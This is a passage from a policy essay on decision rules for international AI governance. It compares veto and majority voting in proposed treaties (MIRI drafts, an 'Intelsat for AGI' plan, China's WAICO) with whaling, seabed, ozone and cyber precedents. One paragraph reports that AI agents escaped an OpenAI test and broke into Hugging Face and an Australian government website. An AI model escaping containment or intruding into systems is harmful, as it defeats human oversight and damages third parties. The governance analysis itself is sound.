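The size of the loss helps explain these outcomes, as the model predicts. Brazil and Peru had small whaling industries to close. But the loss is not always financial. Norway earns very little from whaling, yet its delegates insisted again in 2026 that whales must in principle be available for use. A government that sees a vote as an attack on its rights may keep resisting long after the industry stops mattering to its economy.

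A state also gains more by refusing a rule if it can use the resource without other countries' help. Norway and Japan can hunt whales in their own waters with their own boats and sell the meat at home. The United States can license seabed mining outside the Authority, though its companies may need foreign ships and processing plants. A shipping company needs access to other countries' ports, so its government gains much less by refusing a rule.

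Trade measures can make refusal expensive for states that could otherwise act alone. The ozone treaty's import bans are the best example, and the threat to cut Japan's fishing quota worked as long as Japan had a quota. In the shipping talks, trade pressure worked against the rule because the rule's strongest opponent also had the most valuable market. A majority can rely on trade measures only if it controls more of the trade that matters to the outvoted state than that state controls itself.

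Side payments work best if they go to the states that would otherwise refuse. The ozone fund paid developing countries that had to replace ozone-depleting chemicals. The shipping charge could have raised up to $15 billion a year from 2030, partly to help developing countries. This money would have rewarded many of the framework's supporters but offered little to Saudi Arabia, whose main concern was presumably future oil sales. An affordable payment probably would not have changed the American position either.

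### Votes that nobody calls

The available cases probably make majority voting look safer than it is. If Maggi and Morelli are right, states adopt majority rule mainly where they expect losers to comply. High compliance in bodies that vote would then be weak evidence of what China or Russia would do if the Antarctic commission began to vote. Majorities also choose which votes to call. The IMO usually avoids adopting rules by thin majorities, and supporters of the shipping framework feared in 2025 that they could not win with enough authority. If they had forced a vote and won, the outvoted states might have openly defied the result.

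Consensus bodies have a similar problem. Their members may comply well because any state that expected a rule to be burdensome would already have blocked or weakened it. Comparing compliance rates between the two kinds of body therefore cannot settle the dispute.

The whaling case partly avoids this problem. The whaling states joined the Commission when they and their allies could control its decisions. By 1982 many states without whaling industries had joined, and the whaling states lost a kind of vote they had hardly expected when they accepted the rules. But those rules included an objection clause, which made it safer to join a body that could outvote them. Without that clause, Norway might well have left in the 1980s, or never have joined.

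## Decision rules in proposed and existing AI bodies

The most detailed treaty drafts on frontier AI have no objection clause like the whaling convention's, presumably because one exempt state could build a system the others had agreed not to. A government considering these drafts would want to know which decisions it could block.

### A 15-seat council without a veto

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban the development of *superintelligence*, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, anywhere in the world. The draft appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty's drafters call it illustrative and say they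 are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

The ban works mainly by limiting *training*, the computation that produces an AI model. Developers measure the scale of training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual calculations by a computer. Under the draft's *Article IV*, nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a later draft.

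An Executive Council of 15 states would oversee the limits. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and ten elected members would serve for two years. Each state would have one vote, and none would have a veto. Under *Article III*, the council would seek consensus on matters of substance for only 24 hours, after which a majority of the members present and voting would decide. Ten members would make a quorum.

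| Members voting | Votes needed | Smallest block |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 |

At the minimum quorum of ten, six governments could change the limits for every party, and five could block a change, because a 5–5 tie fails. Abstentions lower these numbers. If four of the ten abstain and the council follows UN practice in not counting them, four votes are enough to change the limits.

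When all 15 members vote, eight are needed to defeat a proposal. But six could block it by staying away, because the other nine would fall short of a quorum. During such a boycott, the council could not decide anything else either.

A boycott would be most effective against emergency measures, which lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General, who heads the treaty's technical staff, can immediately change the training limits, the size at which a computer cluster needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. If the Director-General lowered the training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, for example, six members that preferred the older, looser limit could restore it by staying away for a month.

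Nothing in the article stops the Director-General from issuing the same change again. The council could recall a Director-General who did this, but recall takes a two-thirds majority, so six of the 15 members could block it. An emergency limit could in principle continue month after month with only a minority's support, although the majority would surely call this an abuse.

The treaty's default is much stricter, since a deadlocked council leaves the ban above 10²⁴ FLOP in place. Oddly, exempting one safe activity, such as training a medical model, takes two-thirds of the council, while raising the limit for everyone takes only a simple majority if the Director-General proposes it. Article XIV requires every party's acceptance to change the voting rules, so a single state could block a correction once the treaty is in effect.

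The draft allows quick decisions and gives no state a veto, but the leading AI powers, the United States and China, could each lose a vote on their most valuable industry, with no right to opt out. Leaving would help them little, because *Article XV* requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. By the reasoning of Maggi and Morelli's model, a state that expected to lose important votes would have little reason to join.

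### A council of two

In November 2025 MIRI researchers published another draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which deals with this problem by giving the United States and China each a veto. It keeps the 10²⁴ limit but starts with only those two countries on the council.

| Decision | Book's draft | Later MIRI draft |
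|---|---|---|
| Keep an emergency change after 30 days | Majority of the council members voting | United States and China |
| Allow a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Automatic after 30 days without a response, unless the agency extends its review | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Order a short-notice ("challenge") inspection | Majority of the council | United States and China |
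| Amend the treaty | Every party | United States and China |

Scher and colleagues say the arrangement reflects "underlying geopolitical realities", since no AI agreement would work without both countries. They also want to limit how many parties must agree, so that the rules can change quickly. Other states could join the treaty, and the council could invite some of them to its debates, but they would not have a vote. The council's members would pay the regular budget, whereas all parties share it in the book's draft.

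Both drafts require permission for large training runs below the ban's threshold, but they have opposite defaults. Under the book's draft, a run can go ahead if the agency does nothing, much as a recommended mining plan is approved if the Seabed Authority's Council misses its deadline. Under the later draft, a run cannot start unless both countries' inspectors approve it.

Once training has begun, the same veto can instead keep a run going. The coalition's technical body can pause a run that shows worrying capabilities, but either council member can veto its decisions. As the text is written, the United States could therefore overrule a pause on an American run, and China could do the same for a Chinese one. Either could also let an emergency limit lapse after 30 days.

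Inspections have a similar weakness, because a government whose consent is required could refuse an inspection of its own facilities. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country use its own intelligence services to check on the other. But if one country found a violation and the other blocked the council from acting, the first could only impose its own sanctions or, in the extreme, attack the facility. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled these inspections, has a better default, because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

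A fixed limit on computation also becomes less strict over time. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data let developers get more capable models from the same number of operations. A state that blocks a lower limit therefore allows risk to rise. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP becomes dangerous, a state can use the veto that once protected the ban to block its extension to such models. The whaling ban does not have this problem, because a catch limit of zero is equally strict every year.

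The council could admit more members, but each would get a veto if the consensus rule stayed. If each member independently had an 80 percent chance of approving a proposal, as in the earlier example of voting groups, a council of five would reach consensus 33 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for a council of two.

The objection MIRI discusses most directly is that a country outside the agreement could develop superintelligence while the members held back. Scher and colleagues estimate that without global enforcement, the next closest developer might catch up with the United States and China in a couple of years. MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter and detect such attempts without worldwide membership. This is reasonable while chips remain scarce and hard to make, but less so if developers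 learn to do without them.

### Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, proposes that governments build advanced AI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the plan, called "Intelsat for AGI" after the satellite organisation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Members would ban frontier training outside the project unless the project approved it.

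The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Each member's votes would depend on its share of the equity. The United States would hold 52 percent, the other eight founders would share 15 percent, and 10 percent would go to countries that refrain from frontier training. Later members could buy the remaining 23 percent.

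Most decisions need a simple majority. Major ones, such as deploying a model or setting the values it should follow, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The table assumes that all equity carries votes and that the other eight founders hold equal shares.

| States in favour | Votes (%) | Founders | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
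| United States alone | 52 | 1 | Passes | Fails |
| United States and five other founders | 61.4 | 6 | Passes | Needs 5.3 points more |
| All nine founders | 67 | 9 | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 48 | 8 | Fails | Fails |

The United States can decide ordinary matters alone and block anything. Any four founders can also block a major decision, which needs the support of six of the nine. If the smaller founders held equal shares, four of them would have only 7.5 percent of the votes. China could not block a major decision alone even if it bought the whole 23 percent on offer.

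One major decision is whether to release a model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights can run the model, and can often remove its safeguards with further training. Once copies are public, nobody can recall them. Blocking release keeps the weights secret and leaves members free to publish them later, so a block favours precaution, as a block on the first seabed mine would.

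MacAskill would back the vote with a technical safeguard. If feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that decrypting them required the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. A government that lost the vote could not publish the weights on its own, because it would hold only part of them. Few other regimes have had a comparable safeguard. An outvoted whaling state, for example, could still send out its ships.

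But blocking a release does not stop development. The plan does not list further training as a major decision, so the United States could apparently order a larger run by itself. Members need the project's permission for outside runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, but granting permission is not listed as a major decision either, so the United States could apparently also approve such a run for an American company. The other founders would have physical safeguards, since half of the computing capacity would be outside the United States and the leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. MacAskill does not explain whether one founder could use the switches without the others. If one could, each founder would have a veto over training that the voting rules do not give it.

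Keeping the weights secret also has a drawback, because it leaves a very powerful model in the hands of the project, which the United States would largely control from day to day. MacAskill accepts an American majority because the United States would probably not join without one and because it speeds up decisions. He concedes that the project's membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks this arrangement may be the only feasible way to place any international check on American control.

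The two-thirds vote may be a weaker check than it looks. Companies can buy equity but cannot vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent and the project counted only voting equity, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent, which is just over two-thirds. The only formal limit on it would then be the founders' separate majority, which the draft treaty text in the plan's appendix omits. Under that text, the United States could then release weights or amend the treaty alone.

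MacAskill presents the plan as unfinished and expects many details to be wrong, so this is probably an oversight. Negotiators could fix it by writing the founders' majority into the treaty or capping any member's share of the votes, as Intelsat eventually did.

### Proposals that leave the rule open

Other proposals cover which models to regulate in more detail than how states would settle disagreements. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty requiring close oversight of any model training that uses more than a set amount of computation. A network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would oversee audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The outline of the proposal does not include a rule for resolving disagreements among the institutes.

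The voting rule would largely determine how effective a power to pause AI projects would be. Scholefield and colleagues list seven AI safety institutes or similar bodies, in the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. If a pause needed five of seven votes, three institutes could block it and keep a dangerous project going, whereas if a project needed five votes to continue, three could stop it.

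The institutes would probably disagree fairly often, because tests of AI models are still unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British institute's statement that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. If a developer needed the institutes' votes to continue, it would bear the burden of this uncertainty, and a few institutes could hold up a useful model on weak evidence or to protect a national competitor.

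*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a limit of 10²¹ FLOP. The treaty's parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Scholefield and colleagues compare this with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, 10,000 times higher, proposed by the campaign group PauseAI. Blocking a change to the limit would therefore preserve a very strict rule under the treaty but a much looser one under PauseAI's proposal.

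Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think limits may need revision every couple of months. A body that meets once a year would leave an outdated limit in force for most of the year, even if nobody objected to changing it. The book's draft avoids this with its 24-hour rule and emergency powers, though those powers still depend on a council that can assemble a quorum within a month.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

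Governments have already agreed on a decision rule for one AI body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China proposed WAICO and will host it, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and ten African states among the founders. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

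All members sit on WAICO's Council, and two-thirds of them make a quorum. Under Article 7 of the agreement, they decide by consensus, but once they have exhausted every effort to reach it, they can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so the table starts with three members.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed at quorum | Smallest block at quorum | Smallest block if all vote |
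|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| 34 | 23 | 16 | 8 | 12 |

A decision among 29 members could pass with 14 votes, not the 13 that Magliveras (2026) calculates, because two-thirds of 20 votes is 13.3. Magliveras also warns that one member could decide for all in a body of three, but this could happen only if every other member present abstained, since a single vote against would defeat a lone supporter. The underlying worry is fair, because a handful of early members could set the organisation's procedures before most signatories had ratified.

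China has no formal veto, although it will have considerable influence as founder and host. The ten African founders could together block a decision even if all 29 states voted. If all 34 signatories joined, blocking would take 12 votes, and the addition of Togo and Sudan would bring the number of African members to 12. Richer members would pay more but would not get more votes.

This suits the organisation's stated purpose. China's president, Xi Jinping, said WAICO answers the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO's functions include helping members build their AI capabilities, aligning technical standards and promoting global governance. It deals only with civilian AI.

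A researcher quoted in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance* sees WAICO as an attempt to normalise China's alternative to rights-based AI governance. The researcher also thinks China's bid for leadership is still more aspiration than achievement, but that Europe should take it seriously. The more immediate limitation is that the United States has not signed, so no majority of WAICO's members could bind the American companies that build many of the most capable models.

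Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, warns that conflicting interests among members could deadlock WAICO, as often happens at the International Atomic Energy Agency. It recommends starting with a general framework convention and adding stricter protocols as members come to agree. WAICO's option to vote already reduces the risk of deadlock inside the Council. Protocols would be more useful for commitments that states have to ratify, because willing members could go ahead without the rest. They would do little to restrain a leading AI developer that declined to sign.

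### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted terms of reference for two bodies open to a much wider range of views, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All 193 member states could take part in the Dialogue's first session, in Geneva in July 2026, and participants had the panel's first report to consider, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

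The case for including every state is that AI will affect all of them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". But states in the Dialogue have little to block. Magliveras points out that neither UN body can produce binding regulation, and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. A state can ignore a recommendation it dislikes, so even a unanimous one would not stop a training run.

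This could make the two bodies more useful as sources of shared evidence than as regulators. In the Antarctic commission, governments can block a measure and dispute the scientific advice behind it. A panel separate from the negotiations makes it harder for a government to do both, though the government can still reject the panel's findings.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a framework instrument with annexes that governments would negotiate and carry out. One part would create a common framework for evaluating frontier models. If 193 states had to adopt such an annex by consensus, any one of them could block it. If a two-thirds majority were enough, blocking it would take 65 opponents if every state voted. An annex would be ineffective without the main AI developers under either rule, but a two-thirds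 vote would prevent a single state with no frontier companies from holding up the rest.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention requires parties to ensure that AI is developed and used in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments negotiated it for about two years and opened it for signature in September 2024. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) describes "trade-offs made to achieve consensus" in the negotiations.

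The main trade-off concerned private companies. Parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each party can either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The United States had wanted the convention to cover only the public sector. It took part as an observer without a vote, so its bargaining power came from the other governments wanting it to sign. The maritime powers had a similar advantage in the law of the sea talks.

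Hoxtell (2025), who led the writing of the same institute's full report on the convention, argues that its general principles make it flexible and robust as technology changes, but expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit its effectiveness. This is a serious gap for frontier AI, since private companies do most of the development. Underdal's law would imply much the same result, an agreement that requires little of the states with the largest AI industries.

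A vote might not have produced a better treaty. A majority could have adopted stricter duties for companies, but could not have made the United States or any other government ratify them. The concessions won American support, and the United States signed on the first day. But by August 2026 fewer than half of the eligible states had signed the convention and none had ratified it, according to Magliveras.

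## Conditions for applying these rules to frontier AI

The Seabed Authority can offer a mining company a tract of seabed that belongs to no state and that other members' companies must leave alone. A body for frontier AI would have nothing comparable to offer, because the few companies that build the most capable systems, mostly American and Chinese, do so in data centres on national territory. These companies also don't draw on a shared stock as krill fleets do, since a training run in California doesn't reduce the ability of developers in Beijing to train their own systems.

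An AI body would therefore have to limit what states allow at home, as the ozone treaty did. That treaty is also the closer comparison because a few companies made most of the CFCs and the damage crossed borders. But those companies had substitutes for CFCs to sell, which nobody has for a more capable model.

A state can develop frontier AI without other states' permission, but it still needs some help from them. American companies design most of the leading chips, a Taiwanese company manufactures them, and one Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing them. These suppliers' governments therefore have some of the influence over developers that the Seabed Authority gets from its treaty.

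The comparison still holds in that a state that slows its own developers gives up income and perhaps military advantage, while other countries share the added safety. Other countries also share the harm if the state does nothing. In July 2026, AI agents that escaped an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website in June, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that the threat "does not respect the borders we defend".

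How much a partial agreement would achieve depends on how the danger arises. Suppose five developers each have a 2 percent chance per year of losing control of a system, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 percent a year. If four of them stop, the chance falls to 2 percent, so a limit that one state ignores still removes most of the risk. The fisheries comparison works for this kind of danger. It fails if any developer that keeps going is bound to reach the same dangerous capability, because the others' restraint then only delays the danger, and not for long if the remaining developer is already ahead.

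### The cyber norms talks

The UN's talks on cyber attacks are the nearest precedent, because they also concerned software that states can develop at home, hide from each other and use as a weapon. Groups of government experts held the talks and decided by consensus. In 2015 experts from 20 states, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on a report containing 11 voluntary norms, including that a state should not knowingly damage another's critical infrastructure. The General Assembly endorsed the report without a vote.

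That December, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The norms had no inspectors or penalties, so Russia had risked little by agreeing to them.

A new group of 25 states failed to agree on a report in June 2017. The United States and its allies wanted it to explain how international law applies to cyber operations, including the right of self-defence, countermeasures and the law of armed conflict. Cuba's expert objected publicly that this would legitimise military responses to cyber attacks, and observers reported that Russia and China also opposed it. States had been able to reach consensus while the text stayed general, but they could not agree on how a state could respond when another state broke the rules.

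In 2018 the General Assembly set up two competing groups, one proposed by Russia and the other by the United States. Both reached consensus in 2021, mostly by confirming what states had accepted in 2015. In July 2025 states agreed to create a permanent forum. Consensus therefore kept the rival powers talking for a decade, but the norms are still voluntary.

AI talks would have two advantages over the cyber talks. Large training runs are harder to hide than malicious code, and some AI companies are asking governments to act. If the cyber talks are a guide, though, governments could agree on principles within a year or so and then spend much longer arguing about inspections and penalties.

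### What governments said in 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's September 2026 debate, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September France convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

The United States rejected international control of AI in both the Assembly and the Council. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Trump told the Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that each country's own representatives should legislate for its people, that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand, and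 that international bodies should stick to sharing best practices. The United States had already rejected "centralized control" of AI at a Council meeting in 2025, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

A democratic argument for this position is that American voters can remove a Congress that regulates AI badly but could not remove an international council. This argument is less persuasive for Australians, who have no vote on an American company's safeguards.

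China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for a "consensus-based" system of global governance, with technical standards and emergency measures, as soon as possible, according to the Russian news site CNews (2026). *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that Fu accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological edge. Russia's delegate said that each state should decide its own controls and that international talks must be between governments and rest on consensus, according to Xinhua.

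Two days before the Council met, 20 countries and the European Union issued a joint appeal, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026). Finland and Norway led it, and the signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) sets out their requests:

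- Companies should accept mandatory testing before release, and independent evaluators should have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

The signatories did not ask for a pause or slowdown. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within the UN, but told Politico that the form should stay open so that nobody rejects the idea just because it involves the UN, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr (2026).

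The United States and China then made a small agreement of their own, announcing on 25 September a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that their published texts are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The White House did not specify which agencies would run the channel or which incidents would count, according to Arab48 (2026).

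According to US treasury secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed when they met again in Shenzhen in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement.

Britain has the most ambitious timetable. It will chair the G20 in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants it to agree on a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

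### Are the main developers members?

No body that could limit frontier AI by treaty yet has both the United States and China as members. Neither signed the September appeal. Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* reports that Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign either. The United States is not a member of China's new cooperation organisation, and the bilateral dialogue includes both countries but has no rules. All seven states belong to the G20, which is a good reason for Britain to start there, though G20 leaders issue declarations, not binding law.

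Stubb hopes the appeal will build momentum and bring in more of the leading players. Canada did something similar with landmines, but each state that joined that ban made its own fields safer whether or not Russia joined. The September signatories have few frontier developers to restrain, so limits on themselves would make them little safer. Their agreement would matter mainly as a draft for others to join or as a basis for controlling which models companies can sell to them.

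A different view is that countries outside the leading two should become developers. Uppsala University (2026) describes a proposal, made in a memo, for "AI bridge powers", meaning mid-sized economies, to pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models. According to the memo, they would otherwise either fall behind or depend on foreign systems whose owners could restrict the service or withhold the best models.

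That would give those countries something to bargain with, and a project run by several governments might be easier to inspect than a private company. But it would also add a developer. In the earlier example, a sixth developer with the same 2 percent risk raises the chance of at least one loss of control from 9.6 to 11.4 percent a year. Any later limit would also cover the whole frontier only if the new project accepted it.

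### Is restraint the default, or can it come quickly?

Training frontier AI is allowed by default, subject to national law, so a state that blocks or delays an international limit lets training continue, as with krill fishing. Under a ban, a state that blocked changes would instead keep training prohibited. But states have found bans easiest to adopt when few of them depended on the activity, and the frontier AI companies are already large businesses.

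If states cannot agree on a restrictive default, they need a way to impose limits quickly. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR published an 11-week investigation of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, a leading developer. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. AI assistance accounted for most of the acceleration.

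The table converts the time that some international procedures take into progress at the earlier pace, by multiplying by 1.9.

| Procedure | Time | Equivalent progress at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Seabed Council, from the end of its July 2026 session to the next one | 7½ months | 14 months |
| Ozone adjustment, from proposal to binding rule, at the usual minimum | 1 year | 1.9 years |
| Manchester Compact, from Burnham's announcement to the planned agreement | 1 year | 1.9 years |
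| Shipping framework, from approval to earliest effect | 3 years 10 months | 7.3 years |
| Ross Sea reserve, from first proposal to adoption | 4 years | 7.6 years |

These are rough figures for one company, and benchmark scores don't measure danger. Using METR's interval, the one-year rows could range from 1.5 to 2.8 years. The calculation also assumes a constant pace, but METR saw no significant bottlenecks to further acceleration, so the longer rows probably understate the problem. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI that can improve itself without people less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong.

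Burnham has conceded that the world cannot wait for the leaders' summit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). Governments have not done so, and the deadline is about to pass.

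METR's findings also bear on what a quick limit should cover. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A body that met on the Seabed Council's calendar would have had no session between the second and the third, and a rule that applied only at release would have covered none of them. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, so limits on the size of a training run, the main tool in existing treaty drafts, might have done little to prevent it. Limits on a company's total computing power could do more, because AI systems that help with research also need chips.

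The United States objects that restraint would itself do damage. Kratsios told the Council that rapid progress was "not a reason to pause" development or constrain it with new global structures, according to Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). A fast procedure would make mistakes, since it would act on early and disputed evidence. Both MIRI drafts let emergency limits lapse unless members confirm them. This would reduce the harm from a false alarm, but states that could prevent confirmation would regain the power to block.

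Companies could also slow down without waiting for governments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown in September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it. Neither Trump nor Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did. A voluntary slowdown could begin sooner than any treaty, but each company could end it whenever it thought a competitor was pulling ahead.

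### Can a developer state block every limit on itself?

If the United States and China could each veto any limit on frontier AI, each could keep its own companies free of such limits. By Underdal's reasoning, the rules would then go no further than the less willing of the two would accept. Both already have a veto in the Security Council. The G20 works by consensus, but in November 2025 the leaders meeting in Johannesburg adopted a declaration despite a US boycott and objection. The declaration did not change American policy.

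China and Russia both call for "consensus" in AI governance. They may mean only broad agreement, as diplomats often do, and China has accepted a two-thirds vote in its own AI organisation. But that organisation does not regulate frontier training, and their record on Antarctica suggests that both countries value the right to object when their interests are involved.

A chamber of developer states could give its members some protection without giving each a veto. The wording of the voting rule would matter a great deal because the chamber would be small. The Seabed Council's rule blocks a decision if a majority of a chamber votes against it, while the ozone treaty requires a majority of each group to vote in favour. The table shows how many members of the chamber would have to vote against a decision to block it under each rule, if every member voted.

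| States in the chamber | Opponents needed, seabed wording | Opponents needed, ozone wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |

If the United States and China were the only members of the chamber, the ozone wording would give each a veto. Under the seabed wording, either country could impose a limit that the other opposed if enough other members supported it. It is hard to imagine either signing a treaty with that wording today.

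This is the main argument for accepting vetoes, and Scher and colleagues use it to justify their two-country council. A compromise would be to let each developer state veto permanent rules but not inspections or short pauses. A state would then keep control over its long-term obligations, and the others could still react to a dangerous system. Developer states would still be conceding a lot, because a company could lose its lead during a two-month pause.

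No member of the 35-seat board of the IAEA, Stubb's preferred model, has a veto. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. But the agency cannot impose sanctions. It can only report a breach to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action against an ally. The five states that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty recognises as nuclear powers also choose which of their facilities to open to inspection, because governments designed the system mainly to keep other countries from getting the bomb. An AI agency with the same exemptions would leave out the United States and China, whose companies most need checking.

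### Can members verify compliance?

A government is more likely to keep to a limit if it can tell whether its rivals are doing so. Large data centres are visible, use a great deal of electricity and need chips from a few suppliers. Better research methods are much harder to detect, and they matter more if METR is right about the causes of the acceleration.

METR's work at Anthropic is probably the closest thing so far to a trial inspection. The company invited the evaluators, gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models and let them interview staff, but kept the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators could share their main conclusions freely and disclose whether important findings depended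 on the redacted material.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

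Treaty inspectors would face a worse version of the same difficulty. They would not have to publish what they saw, but China and the United States would each have to trust reports on the other's laboratories with the key evidence missing. If each country sent its own inspectors instead, those inspectors could take the other's methods home.

Full access would not end all disputes either. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. In the Antarctic commission, governments have used disagreements among scientists as a reason to wait, and governments could do the same with frontier AI.

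National capacity is uneven too. The American government's AI testing centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to WFTV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Some useful exchanges are under way, and Bessent expected the talks in Shenzhen to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would help two governments recognise the same danger but would not show whether either was hiding a model.

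Those who think verification is good enough to start with can reply that inspectors don't need to catch every violation. Suppose a state would gain 50 units from cheating and has a 30 percent chance of being caught. A penalty of more than about 167 units would deter it, since 30 percent of 167 is about 50. Severe penalties can therefore make up for poor detection, but only if somebody is able to impose them on the United States or China.

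### Does leaving cost more than staying?

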